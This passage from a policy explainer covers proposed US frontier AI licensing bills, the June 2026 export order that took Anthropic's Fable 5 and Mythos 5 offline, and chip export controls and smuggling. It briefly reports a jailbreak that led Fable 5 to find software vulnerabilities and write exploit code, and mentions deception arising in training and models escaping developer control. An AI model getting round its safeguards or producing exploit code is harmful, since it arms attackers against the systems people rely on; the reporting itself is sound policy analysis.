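Licensing returned to the agenda in autumn 2026. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go further by requiring a federal permit for work on advanced AI. Crowell & Moring see support for frontier AI rules in both parties, but they expect a Democratic Congress and a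 Republican president to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

### Drugs, aircraft and reactors

Supporters of AI licences often cite industries that already work this way. A drug company tests a new compound in the laboratory and on animals before asking the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to try it on people. It then runs trials on larger and larger groups before the FDA decides whether the company may sell the drug. An aircraft maker needs one certificate for a design and another to manufacture copies of it. The builder of a nuclear reactor has traditionally needed a construction permit and then an operating licence.

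Mark and Scher think AI regulators could borrow from all of these. The FDA's process shows how to involve a regulator from early on, and reactor licensing shows how to require protection against accidents. For AI, that protection might mean keeping a model on computers with no outside connection and making its weights hard to steal.

These regulators can refuse an application on evidence that most experts accept. A drug trial compares patients who took the drug with patients who didn't. Under American guidance for large aircraft, a catastrophic failure is acceptable only if engineers expect it less than about once in a billion flight hours. They can estimate this from the failure rates of the parts. AI has no comparable test. Smith wrote in 2024 that the science of evaluating models was in its infancy and that developers were still discovering safety problems after release. Testers can show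 that a model can do something dangerous, but if they find nothing, they may have asked the wrong questions.

The outcome may therefore depend on who bears the burden of proof. ControlAI would make the developer show that a system with dangerous capabilities was safe. If nobody knew how to show that, the regulator would have to refuse. Under S. 5616, the office had to find that the risks were insufficiently mitigated, so the same ignorance could have helped the developer.

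The comparison with drugs also fails because a model can cause harm before its developer releases it, while an unapproved drug in a laboratory is dangerous to very few people. Smith gives the example of a rival country stealing a model from a poorly secured cluster. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) notes that dangerous traits such as deceptiveness are likely to arise during training, when they are hardest to detect.

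This is a good reason to license training as well as release. But a regulator that decides before training has no model to examine, so it has to judge the developer's predictions and plans. The Center for AI Policy's bill tried to address this by asking applicants to forecast the model's abilities and to say what they would do if the forecasts proved wrong, up to halting the run. Smith recommends testing at regular intervals during training, which is the closest equivalent to a drug's successive trials.

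Speed is another problem. The FDA usually takes ten months or more to review a new drug, and the drug doesn't change in that time, but a frontier developer might have trained a successor to its model by then. Mark and Scher, who support approval regulation, think ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for AI.

### Incumbents, expertise and open models

Critics of licensing often warn of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it supervises. Established developers can afford lawyers and compliance staff, and Smith warns that excessive rules could keep a few of them dominant. The Center for AI Policy's bill would have scored applicants partly on their resources and reputation, which a new company has had little chance to build. Thezvi, who liked much of the bill, worried that officials could use such criteria to refuse a permit to someone they disliked,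 such as Elon Musk. ControlAI's balanced commission might reduce political favouritism, but the agency's reliance on fees could make it more sympathetic to the companies that pay them.

A licence would probably add little to the existing barriers at the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and count only five to ten American companies that build such systems. Any company with enough money for the chips could also afford to apply for a licence. The objection is stronger against ControlAI's other two licences, because a start-up that had never trained a model would need permission to sell a scheduling tool built on someone else's model.

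Companies can also benefit from rules that are too weak. In autumn 2026, Anthropic shared a draft bill with members of Congress. The framework behind it would cover a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its annual AI research budget exceeded $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). These thresholds would exempt small rivals, so the proposal is hard to describe as an attempt to keep them out. But the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, and only if that risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* adds that developers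 could end up paying their own evaluators, creating a conflict of interest.

A second objection is that regulators know less about AI than the companies do. Smith accepts that most of the expertise is in industry and universities. Legislators have mainly responded by making it easier to hire. The Center for AI Policy's bill would have let the agency pay many of its staff 150% of normal government rates, and S. 5616 would have exempted up to 50 staff from civil service rules. Frontier developers can still offer far more. Under S. 2938, the Department of Energy would spend about a year testing models before recommending how to license them. Officials would gain experience, but releases would remain unrestricted during that year, when models could improve a great deal.

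Licensing would be especially hard on developers that publish their weights. ControlAI's proposal requires shutdown procedures, and the Center for AI Policy's bill would have judged applicants on their plans to trace, monitor and if necessary shut down their models. Developers cannot shut down copies that other people have downloaded. The Center's bill exempted open-source projects from application fees, but this would not have helped much if they could not meet the criteria. Supporters of licensing can reply that a dangerous model should not be open if nobody can recall it. The burden would fall on researchers and small companies, which use open models because they can study and adapt them without asking permission, though they could still use models trained below the threshold.

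Companies could still become good at applications without becoming any safer. ControlAI's applicants would submit a plan, and a well-written plan is weak evidence of how engineers will behave under pressure. Thezvi disliked awarding points for safety measures and would have preferred firm requirements, though he recognised that companies can follow the letter of a requirement while defeating its purpose. An official with discretion can refuse a developer that is plainly doing this, but can also refuse one for a bad reason. Licensing bodies in other industries have the same difficulty, but they can at least check their judgement against crashes and patient deaths. An AI regulator that waited for similar evidence might get it only after a catastrophe.

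### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for entity-based regulation, in which the law applies to the companies that build frontier AI, whatever the properties of a particular model. Their illustrative wording would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planned to in the current one.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's main complaint about compute thresholds is that they become outdated. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which had learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. It performed better when given more computing power to reason with, which does not count as training compute. A smaller version, o1-mini, could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics. In their view, o1-mini would almost certainly have fallen below the 10^26 threshold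 in SB 1047, a Californian safety bill that the governor vetoed that month.

They also consider making dangerous abilities the trigger, but conclude that this would discourage developers from looking for them. Some risks do not come from any one model. An employee might sabotage the company's safety systems, or a spy might steal a training method. Two models could each be fairly safe alone but dangerous together, for instance if one was a capable agent and the other knew a lot about pathogens.

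Banks are the best comparison for AI developers. A bank's failure can suddenly make a sound financial product risky, so American law supervises the institution as well as what it sells. Similarly, an AI model can become more dangerous after release because of something its developer does, such as removing a safeguard or connecting it to new tools, which isn't usually true of a drug and its maker.

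If the imagined developer spent $1.5 billion a year, this approach would cover all its work, including small distilled models and models kept for internal use. The approach would not cover its 9 × 10^25 FLOP model if it spent $300 million, although ControlAI would require a licence for that model. Falling costs would make such cases more common. A company could also try to divide its spending among subsidiaries, so Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for rules that cover closely related groups.

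Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open what the covered companies would have to do. Congress could ask them only to publish information, or it could make them get a licence to operate, as banks do. The FRONTIER Act already selects companies partly by their finances, and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would add federal charters.

### Licensing and free speech

When the Center for AI Policy published its model bill, Will Duffield of the Cato Institute called it an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint", as quoted by thezvi. He argued that code and language model output are speech, so requiring a permit to build or release a model means requiring a permit to speak.

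The *Bernstein* case gives this argument some support. Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as an academic project. The government treated encryption software as a weapon for export purposes, and Bernstein said the licensing rules prevented him from publishing the program or discussing it at conferences. A federal district court ruled in 1996 that source code was speech. An appeals panel also ruled for him in 1999, largely because the rules gave officials too much discretion and applicants too little protection. The panel's decision is not binding, because the appeals court withdrew it to rehear the case and the government then relaxed its rules.

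Mark and Scher think courts would probably protect the training algorithms that engineers write and discuss with one another, but not the weights. A licence to train restricts running an algorithm on a very large scale, not publishing it. Courts have often let the government regulate what software does, even when the code may also be speech. Mark and Scher's examples include files for making untraceable guns and a program that gave trading advice to investors. A developer could cite *Minneapolis Star* (1983), in which the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on newspapers' paper and ink, and argue that if the state cannot single out the materials of publishing, it should not be able to single out the computing power behind a language model. The Supreme Court has not ruled on the question.

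Even if training or release is speech, a licence can be lawful. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that required cinemas to submit films to a board of censors, because the procedure gave exhibitors too little protection. The Court did not forbid all advance review. From this and later cases, Mark and Scher derive four safeguards: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. A scheme that did not depend on the content of speech, like a permit system for events in a public park, might not need these safeguards.

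Safety tests often do concern content, as when an evaluator asks a model for instructions to make a biological weapon and judges what it writes. The government may then have to show that its rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which is difficult but not impossible. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid Americans to train designated terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, without proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher infer that a licensing agency could rely on future dangers that would be too speculative to justify a ban on publishing research.

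ControlAI's brief would need the most work to meet these standards, because it has no deadline or appeal. S. 5616 had deadlines, written explanations and a defined list of risks, but its appeal went only to the Secretary of Commerce. Anthropic's draft comes closest, since the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge before it could halt a model.

The government's burden of proof is the hardest safeguard to reconcile with ControlAI's scheme, which depends on making developers prove that their systems are safe. Congress could try to combine the two by having the developer submit its evidence first and making the agency defend any refusal in court. Anthropic's draft avoids the conflict by not requiring a licence. A developer could go ahead unless the government won its case, and the government could block only the release or use of a model, not its training.

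## An export licence that took a model offline: Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

Congress had passed none of these licensing bills by June 2026, when the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that the company needed a licence for two models it had released three days earlier. The department relied on export law, which exists to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign rivals. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everyone.

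### From the executive order to the shutdown

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. President Trump responded on 2 June with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). He had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026).

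The order gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use classified tests of cyber capabilities to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

Trump's order stated that nothing in this part authorised a mandatory licence for developing or releasing AI models. But another clause preserved agencies' existing legal powers, and the Commerce Department had the power to license exports.

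Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. With the right prompts, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the government about the findings.

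The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic had refused. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), he described the jailbreak as enabling the use of a cyber weapon. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read code and fix its flaws.

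The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The order applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Lutnick also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

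The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably verify users' nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). An internet address gives a user's rough location but not their citizenship. If Anthropic had blocked only connections from abroad, a foreign student in Boston would still have had access. The company therefore disabled both models for all customers within hours, but kept its older models online.

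### Eighteen days of negotiation

On 14 June, more than 120 cybersecurity and technology professionals asked the government to lift the controls, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. Researchers who look for flaws to fix them had also lost access to the models.

Anthropic meanwhile tested whether other models could do what the Amazon researchers had reported. It found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If this is right, the shutdown denied attackers very little. But Anthropic stood to gain from this result, and the government's letter contained no technical details to compare it with.

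On 26 June, Lutnick partly relented and allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign employees could also use the model again. Fable 5, the version meant for the public, stayed blocked. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

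Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. According to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026), the withdrawal letter cited Anthropic's commitments to look for security risks and report them, disclose malicious uses of the two models, and work with the government on how to release current and future models. He could reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

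Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the Amazon technique. It says the classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and computing power for joint research.

The commitments about future releases had little to do with one jailbreak. Ten days before the shutdown, the executive order had made this kind of cooperation voluntary. Anthropic had worked with the government on testing for nearly two years, so it might have agreed to most of these commitments anyway, but it made them while the government was blocking its best product.

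### Is-informed letters and deemed exports

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It usually controls exports by publishing a list of items that companies need a licence to send to certain countries, but adding to the list can take months. BIS can instead notify a single company by "is-informed" letter that it needs a licence for a particular item. The requirement takes effect at once and without public notice. BIS had often used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

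Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other was a regulation, section 744.22(b), that lets BIS require a licence when an item might be diverted to military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia.

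The second ground poorly supports an order this broad. Fear of Chinese or Russian intelligence might justify blocking users connected with those countries, but Lutnick's order also covered people with no such connection, such as a dentist in Denmark. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible.

Four members of the House of Representatives, including Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, questioned the other ground in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter they sent to Lutnick on 18 June. They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that the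 order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one (S&P Global, 2026). Is-informed letters, he said, do not necessarily follow the same process as decisions on licence applications, but his answer does not settle what the emerging technology provision requires.

The order could cover people inside the United States because of the deemed export rule. If an American company shows controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. For example, letting a Canadian engineer open a controlled design file in San Francisco counts as an export to Canada. The rule does not apply to lawful permanent residents.

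The deemed-export rule applies only if the company "releases" technology or source code to a foreign national. Anthropic probably does so when such an engineer works directly with the model weights, because the weights are the technology. A customer never sees the weights, only the answers that Anthropic's servers return when she sends a prompt.

BIS had previously considered remote use of software to be a service rather than an export. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. In January, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it.

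The government could reply that access to a model reveals more than access to ordinary software, because a rival could train a similar model on its answers, a technique called distillation. *Harvard Law Review* questions this argument because the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from it.

Rozenshtein, a law professor, suggests a different argument, that an answer containing working attack code might itself be controlled, because the regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use other controlled items. This would be a good reason to stop Fable 5 from giving such answers. It would justify blocking all foreign users only if Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably prevent those answers, which was the point in dispute. Lutnick's order also named the models, not particular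 outputs.

No court ruled on whether this was lawful. Legion LegalTech, a start-up that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. It dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by its lawyers' firm, Spencer Fane. A later challenger would also have to contend with the 2018 Act, which exempts most export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people normally use to challenge a federal agency. They would have to show that the government had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution; showing that the decision was unreasonable would not be enough.

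### The charge of licensing without a statute

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on the day Lutnick partly relented. It had planned to open the model to everyone but, at the government's request, released it first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July. In early August, the administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework but did not publish it.

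The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, bases its argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* on these events. It argues that the administration now decides which standards frontier models must meet, who gets them early and when the public may use them, although Congress never gave it that role. The government did not have to send OpenAI an is-informed letter, because the company had seen what happened to Anthropic.

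The Anthropic order imposed a licence requirement in the strict sense, though only for access by foreigners. OpenAI faced no such requirement and could legally have refused the government's request. But when Kessler was asked in July how the government could compel the next developer to come forward, he said that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the voluntary route.

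The administration defends the order as a response to an urgent danger. Kessler said that it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call from Amazon. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an unnamed official had earlier told Axios the model needed to stay locked down until the government's national security systems were better protected, which might take a few weeks. Speed is the best argument for such a power. If a model could help criminals attack hospitals or power grids, a process that began with months of public consultation would be too slow.

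Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models. Two days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory third-party testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The company objected to the procedure, and wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It also argued that if a narrow jailbreak was enough to recall a model, no frontier developer could release anything, because nobody knows how to make safeguards perfect.

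This complaint is hard to dismiss. Anthropic received no hearing or written explanation of the evidence before the order took effect, and officials never published a test it had failed. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation already evaluated frontier models for the government, but no published rule stated which results would lead to which restrictions, as Hoefer notes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026).

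Hoefer distinguishes two standards the government might have been applying. It could restrict a model only if it gives attackers something they can't get elsewhere, or it could restrict any model with a dangerous capability. Anthropic's finding that Kimi K2.7 could do the same things should have ruled out a restriction under the first standard. The finding is irrelevant under the second, but that standard might cover nearly every frontier model. Hoefer sees a real case for the second standard, since no government can take back a capability that has already spread, but the choice between them is too important to leave to a private letter.

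Without a standard, it was also hard to rule out a grudge as the motive for the order. In February and March 2026, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, after a dispute over the military's use of Claude. Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, written before the letter became public, called the order's breadth unprecedented and questioned why the government had singled out Anthropic.

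In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. She called the evidence for those earlier measures "slim" in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Her ruling did not concern the export controls, which may have been better supported by evidence. The Center for American Progress itself accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override.

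### Other powers that need no new law

Lawyers were looking for ways to apply old statutes to AI well before this case. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum from about 2024, ranks federal powers by their usefulness for tracking and licensing frontier AI. It concludes that these powers could not together provide a complete system, but lists several that might provide part of one.

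The memorandum puts the Defense Production Act first. The law dates from the Korean War and Congress must renew it periodically; the version the memorandum describes ran until September 2025. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report on their training runs and safety tests. On its face, the Act also lets the president allocate materials and services for national defence. In theory, the government could reserve scarce chips for developers that met its safety conditions, which would restrain training as well as release. But no president has used the allocation power since the Cold War, and using it to hold back an industry would invite a legal challenge.

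A less coercive part of the Act lets companies make voluntary agreements with the president's approval and protects them from antitrust suits. The memorandum suggests that developers could use it to agree on a pause, or on how fast to increase the size of their training runs. Such an agreement would bind only the companies that joined.

Another possible basis for the Anthropic order is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which underlies many American sanctions. The Treasury has already used it to stop companies from providing some cloud services to Russia. According to *Harvard Law Review*, the Act would have been an even weaker basis for the order, because it protects "informational materials" and has no equivalent of the is-informed letter.

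### What the order could not reach

The case shows that the US government can stop the release of a model within hours if the model runs on the developer's servers and the developer obeys. The controls did not target training, so Anthropic could keep developing other models, and it launched Claude Sonnet 5 around the time the controls ended.

The order did affect development in one way, by cutting off access for Anthropic's foreign employees. Frontier developers depend heavily on foreign researchers, and Rozenshtein points out that some of those excluded might have been needed to fix the problem that worried the government. The employees regained access to Mythos 5 after two weeks. If such a rule were permanent, it could slow a developer considerably, although the researchers might take their knowledge to a company abroad.

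Export law gave Lutnick no power over American users, who lost access in the worldwide shutdown only because Anthropic could not separate them from everyone else. *Transformer* argues that officials knew this and wanted the model off the market entirely. But a developer that verified its customers' nationality in advance could keep serving Americans, including criminals, while obeying the next letter.

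For users abroad, the order worked only against American models on American servers, and Kimi K2.7 remained available throughout. Export rules generally exempt software published without restrictions by its owner, so a developer that releases its weights may not be subject to them. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, a former head of US export controls, warns that strict controls encourage foreign buyers to choose other suppliers, even inferior ones, and other countries to develop alternatives. He cites satellites and encryption as earlier examples. He also thinks weak controls let technology leak to rivals, and he sees no clear solution.

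No second is-informed letter about a model appears to have become public by early December 2026, though BIS does not normally announce such letters. In November, the bureau issued a general rule on remote access, but it concerned foreign data centres that rent out advanced American chips. The same rule formally rescinded a Biden-era regulation that had put model weights on the control list, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). BIS had said in May 2025 that it would not enforce that regulation.

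## Export licences for AI chips

The US government can stop companies from selling a Chinese developer, such as the developer of Kimi K2.7, the advanced chips it needs to train a model, though it cannot forbid the training itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required licences for these sales since October 2022. BIS says the aim is to restrict China's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage".

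### Which chips need a licence

BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. A data-centre chip generally needs a licence for China if its TPP is 4,800 or more. Some slower chips also need one if they have a high performance density, meaning a high TPP for their size. This makes it harder to get around the limit by buying many small chips.

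The original rule of October 2022 covered only chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which were basically identical to its controlled chips but had slower connections, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026). BIS dropped the connection test in October 2023, so these chips needed licences too. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose TPP of about 2,370 kept it under the new limits.

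Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them. BIS claims authority over them through the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to foreign goods made with American technology. A sale from Taiwan to China can therefore need a licence from BIS.

Chips are much easier to control than model weights, partly because they are bulky. The 20,000 H100s in the earlier training example would fill 2,500 large servers. Chips also become outdated, so a developer has to keep buying new ones to stay competitive, whereas a thief needs to steal a set of weights only once.

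### From presumed refusal to a 25% charge

An exporter applies to BIS for a licence, naming the chips, the buyer and the intended use. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy can also review the application. The outcome depends heavily on the review policy. Officials applying a presumption of denial refuse unless there is a good reason to approve, whereas case-by-case review starts with no such presumption.

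In January 2025, the Biden administration tried to extend chip licensing to most of the world. Its AI diffusion rule sorted countries into three tiers, with preferential access for eighteen close allies, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). The same rule put model weights on the control list. The Trump administration never enforced it.

President Trump's policy on China changed several times. In April 2025, his administration began requiring a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China, but in July it told the company it would approve sales. *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China* (Hawkins, 2025) reports that the reversal came during talks in which the United States wanted more rare-earth minerals. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 controls "a negotiating chip".

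In December 2025, Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The chip has more than six times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20. Each chip had to pass through the United States for inspection, and the government would collect a 25% charge, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. A rule in January 2026 replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review.

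The Commerce Department sent Nvidia its draft conditions for these sales. Nvidia then asked Chinese customers for comments and passed on edits from Alibaba and ByteDance, according to a congressional summary of testimony by Nvidia's top lawyer, reported in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*. It is unclear whether the department adopted any of the edits.

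On 19 November 2026, Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the licensing records. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) reports that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China since December and that BIS had approved 879,868, about a quarter. The approvals included about 150,000 Nvidia and AMD chips each for Tencent and ByteDance, nearly 100,000 for the ride-hailing company DiDi, and 75,000 for Alibaba. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* adds 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, and together they account for 31% of the approved chips.

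None of these chips had shipped by 11 May, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler said shipments had begun but were very few, and Nvidia has since stopped them. Chinese regulators had also been considering import limits, so American approval was not the only obstacle. The records therefore show what Washington was willing to allow, but they don't measure how much computing power China gained.

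### Smuggling through third countries

An export licence controls the sale of AI chips, but the buyer can send them elsewhere afterwards. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that export controls rely on verifying who uses a chip after it is sold, but provide no way to do so.

In a typical scheme, a company in Malaysia or Singapore orders servers and says it will use them there. A freight forwarder then sends them to China. In October 2026, police arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business. Prosecutors accuse the owner of using false paperwork to send more than $300 million of servers to China this way. *5G CATS* (2026), which proposes a technical defence against chip trafficking, notes that investigators in such cases work from shipping and payment records months or years later. Chinese law does not forbid reselling these chips, so dealers in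 China can advertise them openly.

The best-known suspected case of diversion to China involves Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore. By November 2025, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to reporting quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The difference of roughly 50,000 does not prove that the chips went to China, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

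American authorities opened an investigation in 2024, but BIS did not add Megaspeed to its Entity List until 23 November 2026. Companies on this list need a licence to receive anything American export law covers, and BIS normally refuses to grant one. In the same rule, BIS added six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not find that any had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026).

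Chris McGuire, a former official, complained that the listing lacked a footnote that BIS had used to cover more foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains that the omission matters less for advanced chips, because a separate rule covers them wherever they are made. The delay was probably more harmful than the missing footnote, because a company can import many chips in two years and a listing does not bring back chips that have already gone to China.

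### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese developer can also use restricted chips without importing them, by renting time on servers in another country. In October 2023, BIS said that exporters could not send advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not say whether that included renting. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

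An interim rule that BIS released on 16 November 2026 addresses rental directly. It requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any foreign data centre they know will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies from China and certain other countries. If a data centre takes on such customers later, its operator needs a licence. Operators that already served them had 90 days from 19 November to obtain one.

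The threshold equals about 750 H100s. At the speeds in the European Commission's sample calculation, that many chips would take about ten months to perform 10^25 operations and almost eight years to train the 9 × 10^25 FLOP model. The rule therefore leaves Chinese companies enough rented compute for small projects but not for frontier training. BIS adds up the compute of data centres that share work over a network, to stop developers from splitting a large run among several small sites. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those that online shops use.

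BIS also began requiring licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the chips' intended use. Companies with American headquarters or parent companies are exempt if their suppliers report the shipments. An American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a local competitor.

The legal basis for the rental rule is uncertain because BIS had previously treated remote access as a service, not an export. The order against Anthropic had the same problem. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had advocated the Remote Access Security Act, which has not become law. The government's position is stronger for the rental rule than for the order, because the rule restricts the export and use of physical chips, which export law plainly covers.

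### How many chips reached China

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. The estimate's 90% confidence interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

For the first, Epoch AI added up public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then increased it to account for undetected cases. The median estimate was 530,000. The result depends heavily on the detection rate, for which Epoch AI considered values from about 10% to 80%.

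For its second method, Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sold. For example, 75 dealers selling 1,600 chips each a year would sell 120,000 in total. After adjusting for chips that bypass these dealers, Epoch AI reached a median estimate of 700,000 chips.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The sellers' claims implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS considered the data unreliable. It estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024. An analyst at the publication ChinaTalk used that estimate to calculate a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Epoch AI's second method also follows the CNAS model, so the rough agreement among these estimates is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent studies would be.

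Trade records are also consistent with large-scale smuggling. China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Differences in how countries record trade could explain part of the gap.

Smuggled chips cost up to about twice the manufacturer's price, so for buyers who can find a smuggler, the controls work more like a tax than a ban.

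### What the controls have cost Chinese developers

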